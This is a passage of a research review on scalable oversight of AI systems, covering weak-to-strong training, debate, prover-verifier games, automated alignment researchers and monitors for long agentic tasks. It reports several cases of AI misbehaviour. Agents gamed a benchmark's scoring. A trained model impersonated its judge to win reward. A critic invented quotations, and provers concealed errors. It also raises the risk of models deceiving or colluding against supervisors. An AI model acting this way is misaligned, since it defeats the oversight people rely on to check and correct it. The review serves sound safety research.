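Leike made this connection in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* (2023), a blog post that accompanied the paper. He wrote that debate and weak-to-strong generalization could each solve the problem alone if they worked perfectly, but he expected to use both. For example, people could judge a set of debates, and a strong model could learn from their verdicts to judge new ones. With recursive reward modeling, people would rate answers with an AI assistant's help, and a strong reward model would learn from those ratings. Weak-to-strong training could also cover tasks where evaluating an answer is no easier than producing it.

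He did not want to rely on weak-to-strong generalization alone, because on tasks that people can't check, they would have to take what he called a "leap of faith on generalization". They might have plenty of evidence from other tasks, but a superhuman model would probably understand which tasks people couldn't check, and it would most naturally turn against them on those. He preferred to use the method as a cross-check. For instance, people could train a model with scalable oversight and then see whether a reward model trained from human labels also rated the first model's behavior as good.

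Ansh similarly found it unclear how anyone could become confident that weak-to-strong training will work on a model that is deliberately working against its supervisors. In their plan, Burns and colleagues dealt with this by assuming that a pretrained model has no long-term goals of its own and so isn't deceptive before further training. They also didn't test what happens when another model trains against a weak-to-strong reward model and has an incentive to exploit its errors.

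Leike also guessed how much each method would have to contribute. His target, which he called a rough guess, was models with up to about 10,000 times the effective pretraining compute of a human-level model. Plain weak-to-strong training might cover a factor of 10, and the relative ease of evaluation another 10 to 100. Debate, recursive reward modeling or other techniques would have to cover the remaining factor of 10 to 100. This breakdown shows that he saw weak-to-strong generalization as an addition to scalable oversight rather than a replacement.

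### Using debate to improve the labels

Lang, Huang and Li tested one such combination at Alibaba in *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025). Two copies of a strong model argued for three turns over whether an answer was correct. A weaker model read the question and the debate and learned to label the answer. The averaged predictions of four such weaker models, each trained on different debates, served as the labels for training the strong model.

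| Dataset | Weak model's accuracy | Strong model's best accuracy | Gap recovered without debate | Gap recovered with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science) | 90.0% | 93.4% | 44.1% | 76.5% |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 86.0% | 89.9% | 51.3% | 69.2% |
| CosmosQA (everyday reasoning) | 87.5% | 89.8% | 30.4% | 56.5% |
| AnthropicHH (preferred responses) | 48.8% | 50.8% | 35.0% | 70.0% |

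The percentages in the last column make the gains look larger than they are, because the gaps are small. On SciQ, debate raised the strong model's accuracy from 91.5% to 92.6%. On AnthropicHH, even the best model was about as accurate as randomly guessing between two options, so recovering 70% of that gap means almost nothing.

Much of the improvement also came from combining several debates. On SciQ, using a single weak model that read one debate per question led to a PGR of 50%, only slightly above the 44% without debate. Using four weak models raised PGR to 53% when they all read the same debates and to 76.5% when they read different ones. Debates longer than three turns did not help, apparently because the debaters struggled to follow long transcripts.

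The two models had 7 billion and 14 billion parameters, so the supervisor was not much weaker than the model it supervised. The study is a first sign that debate can improve weak labels, but it can't show whether this works across the wide capability gaps that Burns and colleagues studied.

### Prover-verifier games

OpenAI continued to work on adversarial games. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, July 2024) describes one that OpenAI's Superalignment Games team used to train models. A strong model, the prover, writes solutions to grade-school math problems, and a much smaller model, the verifier, scores how likely each solution is to be correct.

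The prover plays either a helpful or a sneaky role. It earns reward for convincing the verifier with correct solutions when helpful, and with wrong solutions when sneaky. After each round, the team trains a new verifier on a mix of solutions, including the latest ones. The verifier gets better at catching errors, so the sneaky prover has to make subtler ones.

The game was meant to produce solutions that people can check. When the team trained a model only to reach the right answer, its solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible, and contractors with 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at judging them. After training with the game, the helpful prover wrote solutions that contractors could judge about as well as those from before training, and that were correct much more often. They were still correct less often than those of the model trained only for right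 answers, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax.

Encouragingly, solutions written to convince a small model were also easier for people to check. The sneaky prover's errors became harder for people to spot, but that finding comes from a pilot study with design flaws. Such a prover could supply errors for training critics. For CriticGPT, contractors inserted the errors by hand.

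The game lacks an important part of debate, an opponent who points out what is wrong with a solution. The verifier reads one solution at a time. Kirchner and colleagues compare their setup to NP, where a single piece of evidence is enough, rather than to the longer exchanges that let debate reach PSPACE in theory. They also used known correct answers to decide which solutions to reward, whereas debate is meant for questions whose correct answers aren't known.

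The game also required a verifier of the right size, with between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's compute. Training became unstable when the verifier had only a ten-thousandth, and the verifier stopped getting harder to fool when the two had equal compute. Better settings might fix this, but the team suspected that a verifier can be too weak to check the work.

### The end of the Superalignment team

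Sutskever and Leike resigned on May 14, 2024, leaving about 25 people on the team. OpenAI then disbanded it and said that other research groups would absorb its work, according to Quartz.

OpenAI had promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by July 2023. Six people familiar with the team's work said the team never received anything close to that (Kahn, 2024). They said company leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for more, and one said the shortage had held back its more ambitious ideas. Leike wrote publicly that the team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled for compute. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, thanked him and described a safety approach built around rigorous testing and a tight feedback loop.

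These accounts suggest the program ended because of a conflict over resources and priorities. They give no sign that OpenAI considered weak-to-strong generalization or debate a failure.

Much of the work left OpenAI with its researchers. Lazzaro (2024) reported in *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages* that Leike joined Anthropic within weeks and announced that his new team would study scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalization and automated alignment research. Jeffrey Wu, who had worked on both the summary critiques and the weak-to-strong paper, had also left OpenAI by August, as had Burns and Kirchner, according to Fortune (2024).

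### AI agents take up the problem

In April 2026, Anthropic researchers including Kirchner and Leike gave the problem to AI agents. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu et al., 2026) describes an experiment with nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent devised and tested its own methods and shared its findings with the others. The supervising model had half a billion parameters and the strong model had 4 billion. The main task was to predict which chatbot responses people preferred.

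Two of the researchers had first spent seven days tuning four existing methods, one of which trained the strong model to write critiques for the weak one. Their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, which took 800 hours of combined work and cost about $18,000.

The comparison somewhat favors the agents because they could invent new methods while the researchers only tuned old ones, and they could submit results for scoring as often as they liked. Some agents also gamed the scoring, and the researchers disqualified those entries.

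Transfer to new tasks is a better test of the methods. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the study, gives results for the two methods the team tested this way. The better one reached a PGR of 0.94 on checking math and 0.47 on checking code. The other reached 0.75 on math but made results on code worse.

The team also tried one of the agents' methods on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's production training system. The method estimates which weak labels are probably wrong, partly from the strong model's predictions before any training, and then corrects them. It had reached a PGR of 0.78 on the small models, but on Sonnet 4 it improved the score by only half a point, which could have been chance. The strong model's initial predictions on the production data gave too weak a signal to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that their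 way of obtaining those predictions was too simple, and they tried only one method, so the result is weak evidence that the approach fails at scale.

Anthropic chose weak-to-strong generalization for the study partly because PGR gives agents a single number to improve, which most alignment problems lack. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a follow-up by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, applied the approach to ten other problems that public benchmarks can measure, including deception and sycophancy. People can still understand the methods these agents find. Wen and colleagues expect that to change if agents are rewarded only for results, and suggest training them for legibility, which was also the aim of the prover-verifier game.

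## Debate and critique applied to agents on long tasks

In an agentic task, an agent takes a sequence of actions in an environment, each depending on the results of earlier ones. For example, it might fix a bug by reading files, editing them and running tests. In their 2018 debate proposal, Irving and colleagues dealt only briefly with agents that act in the world. Because an agent can choose each action only after taking the previous one, they concluded that debate would need "one debate per action".

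The evaluator METR reported in November 2026 that public models now succeed about half the time on tasks that take skilled humans up to 27 hours.

### One debate per action

In this scheme, the debaters argue about what the agent should do next. The agent takes the winning action, and a new debate begins. Irving and colleagues treated each debate as an independent game. Debaters may use what they learned in earlier debates, but neither can gain by trading a loss in one debate for a favor in another, because the game is zero-sum.

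Judging every action in a longer task takes more debates and leaves more chances to miss a flaw. In an example with invented numbers, an agent takes 1,000 actions, so judging all of them takes 1,000 debates. If each action independently has a 0.1% chance of containing a flaw that nobody notices, the chance of at least one unnoticed flaw is 1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 63%.

Competition can also keep debaters from learning over a long series of debates. Lechner and colleagues, who showed that a few wrong verdicts can cause many mistakes, constructed cases where opposing debaters can't learn the right answers at all, while cooperating debaters learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. Cooperating debaters can choose arguments for what the judge's verdict will teach them, rather than to win as opposing debaters do. These cases don't show that cooperation is better in general. Irving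 and colleagues had warned that debaters rewarded together could agree on a lie, since nobody can define honesty precisely enough to reward it directly.

### Halving a long process

Irving and colleagues also described a way to check a long simulation without judging every step. For a simulation of 1,000 steps, one debater states the results after 500 steps and after 1,000, and the other challenges one half. After about 10 rounds of halving, they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check.

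Ten rounds takes far less work than 1,000 debates, but the method requires that the steps can be replayed and that the flaw lies in a single step. A calculation can be replayed, but an agent's actions may not be, because a sent email can't be unsent and a website may have changed. A plan can also be harmful because of how its steps combine, even if each step is acceptable.

The method also fails when steps are random. Suppose a simulated sales plan depends on 20 customers who each have a 50% chance of accepting an offer, and Alice reports that all 20 accepted. Each acceptance is plausible, so Bob has no single false step to point to, but the chance that all 20 would accept is about one in a million.

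One fix is to settle all the random choices in advance and include them in the question. The debaters would then have to work out the exact consequences of those choices. Irving and colleagues thought practical systems probably could not learn to do this, especially in a chaotic environment, and they left the problem open.

### Doubly-efficient debate

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proposed protocols that limit the work of both the honest debater and the judge. The honest debater needs little more computation than the task itself requires, and the number of human judgments doesn't grow with the length of the task. In the simplest version for steps without randomness, one debater, Alice, writes out every step, the other, Bob, names one that he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step.

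For random steps, Alice must state the probability of each outcome before anyone knows the result. Alice and Bob then each supply a random number, and the two numbers together determine the result, so neither debater can control it. In the sales example, Alice could state a 50% chance that each customer accepts, but she could no longer choose to have 20 accept. Bob can stop the process at any step and dispute the probability. The judge then samples that step many times and compares the results with Alice's figure.

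One example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out a study and says there is a 75% chance that a person would find a clear flaw in its methods. Bob disputes this. Human raters examine the study, and Alice wins if the share who find such a flaw is close enough to 75%.

The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The debaters can predict human judgments accurately, and those judgments are reliable.
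- A person with enough time could check the whole argument by reading it. This excludes the arguments that make obfuscation possible.
- The judge can sample the disputed step again under the same conditions.
- Small errors don't add up to a large one. Formally, if every stated probability is within δ of the true one, the probability of the final result changes by less than *K* times δ, for some modest number *K*.

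The third assumption is the hardest to meet for an agent acting in the real world, for the same reasons that halving is difficult. The fourth can fail on long tasks, because in the worst case *K* grows in proportion to the number of steps. The number of samples the judge needs grows with the square of *K*, so the method saves work only if *K* grows more slowly than the square root of the task's length. The protocol is also far from practical as written, because its constants require about 20 million samples of the disputed step even when *K* is 1, though proofs like this seldom try to keep such constants small.

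Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate also needs two equally capable models, at least one of them truthful. They replace the opponent with random checks by the judge. Their main protocols work when a result would stay the same even if a small fraction of the human judgments behind it were wrong. If that fraction is 5%, the judge has to check on the order of 20 judgments in the most efficient version, however many the task involved. Chen and colleagues argue that results based on human judgment should tolerate some errors anyway, and that asking several people each question can help. Random checks would not protect against a single ruinous action, such as deleting the only copy of a database.

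### What the judge looks at

Li and colleagues use a long agentic task as the running example for their debate protocol. An agent carries out a social science project, then defends its finished paper and code against an opponent. The task has unwritten requirements, such as not computing results for hundreds of subgroups and then reporting only the most surprising one.

That flaw may be invisible in the finished paper, and each calculation is harmless by itself. It shows up in the trajectory, the full record of the agent's actions and observations. What a judge can catch therefore depends on what the debate or critique is about:

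| What is judged | What the judge can catch | What the judge can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Finished product | Errors in the result, such as a bug | Harmful actions or selective reporting along the way |
| Each action | A dangerous action, before it happens | Harm from a combination of acceptable actions |
| Whole trajectory | Patterns across many actions | Details buried in a long record |

Judging the whole trajectory is the most complete option, but the record may be too long for anyone to read. Irving and colleagues suggested that when there is too much material for the judge, debaters could show small parts of it, as they did with pixels in the digit experiment. This only works if the debaters can't fake the parts they show, which for an agent would require a log that the agent can't edit.

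Debating a finished product can also take many rounds. Suppose Alice supports each claim with 99 subclaims and the argument is three levels deep, which puts about 970,000 claims at the bottom. In Li and colleagues' protocol, if a quarter of Bob's random choices at each level would lead to a false subclaim, one debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a lie. About 300 debates would be enough to catch it 99% of the time. That is much less work than checking every claim, but still a lot of judging for one project.

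### OpenAI's code reviewer

OpenAI has put critique of finished work into everyday use. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) describes a reviewer that OpenAI trained as part of Codex, its coding agent. The reviewer comments on proposed code changes, whether a person or an AI wrote them. Trębacz and colleagues drew on CriticGPT for their methods, but considered it unsuitable for practical use because it was designed for simpler tasks.

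Most earlier automated code reviewers gave the model only the changed lines and perhaps some surrounding code. OpenAI's reviewer can read the whole repository and run code, so it can check whether a change breaks something in another file. When the team gave a GPT-5 model this access, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Training the model specifically for code review improved it further.

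The team accepted missing some bugs to avoid false alarms, because developers ignore a reviewer that wastes their time. A comment is worth making if the time it is expected to save exceeds the time needed to check it plus the expected loss from a false alarm. Suppose catching a bug saves 60 minutes, checking a comment takes 5, and a false alarm does harm equivalent to losing another 10, through distraction and lost trust. The comment is then worth making if it has more than about a 21% chance of being right.

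A reviewer that scores a coding model's work during training can raise more false alarms than one built for developers, since no developer has to read them. It can also use extra information about the task. But a coding model trained on an oversensitive reviewer's scores may become too cautious. Trębacz and colleagues therefore treat the reviewer for developers as a separate training task.

By October 2025, the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 code changes a day from outside OpenAI. It commented on 36% of the changes written entirely by Codex, and authors revised their code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on changes written by people. Many comments were therefore useful, but these figures don't measure how many bugs the reviewer missed.

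A separate test used bugs that people had already confirmed, so it can't measure how well the reviewer finds bugs that people overlook. The reviewer found many of the serious bugs with a small fraction of the computation used to write the code. When the team reduced the reviewer's computation, its performance fell faster on AI-written code than on human-written code.

The same underlying model writes and reviews code, so it could learn to avoid its own checks. The team can't measure this directly, so it compares how often the reviewer makes useful findings in AI-written and human-written code. So far it has seen no meaningful weakening of oversight, but this comparison could easily miss a small number of well-hidden bugs.

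Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance a serious risk because teams may treat a clean review as a guarantee. As an encouraging sign, they also report that fewer accepted changes later needed bug fixes. In April 2026, OpenAI extended this kind of oversight from finished code to agents' actions by having a separate agent review them.

### Debate experiments with language models

Researchers have mostly tested debate on questions with known answers. Many experiments used what the CriticGPT team called a toy setting, in which the questions are about a short story that only the debaters have read. The stories are 5,000 to 8,000 words long, according to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, and the debaters can show the judge verified quotes. Researchers compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an answer that has a 50% chance of being wrong.

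Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debate helped judges who could not see the text they were asked about. The same year, Kenton and colleagues also tested debate on mathematics, coding and logic, and found smaller gains or none when the judge could see all the relevant material. Debate's early success may therefore have come partly from giving judges evidence they lacked. That could make debate useful for overseeing agents, since a judge will rarely have read a whole trajectory.

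*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reported the first increase in judge accuracy from training models to debate, on a reading comprehension task. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) compared debate with three other oversight games, including one about backdoors in code. For a given gap in ability between the overseer and the overseen system, oversight succeeded most often in debate, but success rates fell in every game as the overseen system grew stronger. The paper also warns that advanced debaters might work together to deceive the judge.

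Recent experiments use stronger models and harder tasks. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of models on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. A strong model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. Debate improved judgments for three pairs, mainly by helping judges reject wrong solutions.

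In those three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling whether a solution was correct, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic had no such advantage, and judges checked less when they had a critic. Among the correct verdicts examined, one judge had done its own checking in 67% to 82% without a critic and in 16% to 31% with one. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule. Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and later rebuttals made no measurable difference. This favors critique over full debate when the aim is only to label answers.

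Arcadia Alignment imitated the effect of training by generating many solutions and selecting those that did best with the judge. Without a critic, this selection made solutions to programming problems more convincing but less accurate. Adding a critic prevented this. Also selecting the most effective critiques added little, although the main tests used only 28 questions and could have missed a small benefit.

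*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* trained a model through debate on mathematics problems. When the model trained without an opponent, it learned to fool a weaker AI judge. By 60% of the way through training, nearly all its solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or a critic. With an opponent, accuracy peaked only slightly higher, at 74.7% compared with 72.6%, but it then stayed near its peak instead of falling. That stability is useful because, as with weak-to-strong training, nobody can pick the best moment to stop training without known answers.

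The critic also used tactics that could mislead the judge. In early tests, it won almost every debate by writing long critiques, so the Google DeepMind team limited critiques to 150 words. When the team weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations, and adding a rebuttal made the judge more reliable. The word limit could be a serious problem for long tasks, because a flaw that develops over hundreds of actions may take more than 150 words to explain. The team suggests that debate might help with summarizing coding agents' trajectories, but did not test this.

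None of these experiments had a judge decide a debate about an agent's trajectory, and no such test appears to have been published. Elasky and colleagues left multi-turn tasks to future work. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained models in prover-estimator debate on long texts, but for reasoning tasks rather than agentic ones. *SWE-Debate* (2025) used an agentic task in which agents debated how to fix software problems. Its system solved 41.4% of 500 problems, compared with 38.8% for the best alternative using the same model. This shows that debate can help agents do the work, but not that it helps a weaker judge oversee them. Syed, Ahmed and colleagues reviewed research on agents up to mid-2026 in *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026). They describe the evidence for debate as mainly theoretical and consider it too early to rank oversight methods for agents in real use.

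### Finding evidence in long tasks

Any judge of a long task would have to find the few decisions that matter. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, other researchers (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) built a test of whether AI monitors can do this in software projects. In one part, they changed what a program does without making any of its existing tests fail, and the monitor had to find the changes. For example, they replaced a scoring rule that required exact matches with one that accepted similar meanings.

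Another part used records of real sessions in which a user later objected to something the agent did, such as deleting saved data. The monitor received only the record up to the objection and had to identify that action and the evidence for it. None of the eight models scored above 0.61 out of 1 on any measure. Sun and colleagues improved most results by organizing the record into a graph that links each action to the request behind it and the agent's response. A debate judge could use the same kind of graph to look up a disputed action.

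In *VeriHarness*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) studied how to check finished reports, spreadsheets and code from long tasks. They had a model attempt each task ten times and compared the results. On a set of professional tasks, 34% of the values that all ten attempts agreed on were wrong. When the attempts disagreed, at least one had the right value 74% of the time, but the most common value was right only 47% of the time.

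Their system therefore checks claims against the files the agent worked with. One copy of the model investigates disagreements between attempts, and another looks for errors in claims that appear in every attempt. In an example from the paper, three attempts give different figures for a company's revenue because two used a draft report. The first copy finds the final report and uses it to settle the figure. All three attempts also give the figure in dollars, and the second copy discovers that it should be in euros. Compared with a single attempt, the full system raised average scores by 6.2 points for one model and 6.4 for another.

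Two debaters built from the same model could both make a mistake like the one about the currency. If each gave its own answer, they would agree and have nothing to debate. A critic rewarded for finding flaws has an incentive to question the shared answer, but it still has to identify the currency as something to check and have access to the files. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, a verifier with the same files and tools, but without their procedure and its written advice on common errors, improved the choice of the best attempt only about half as much.
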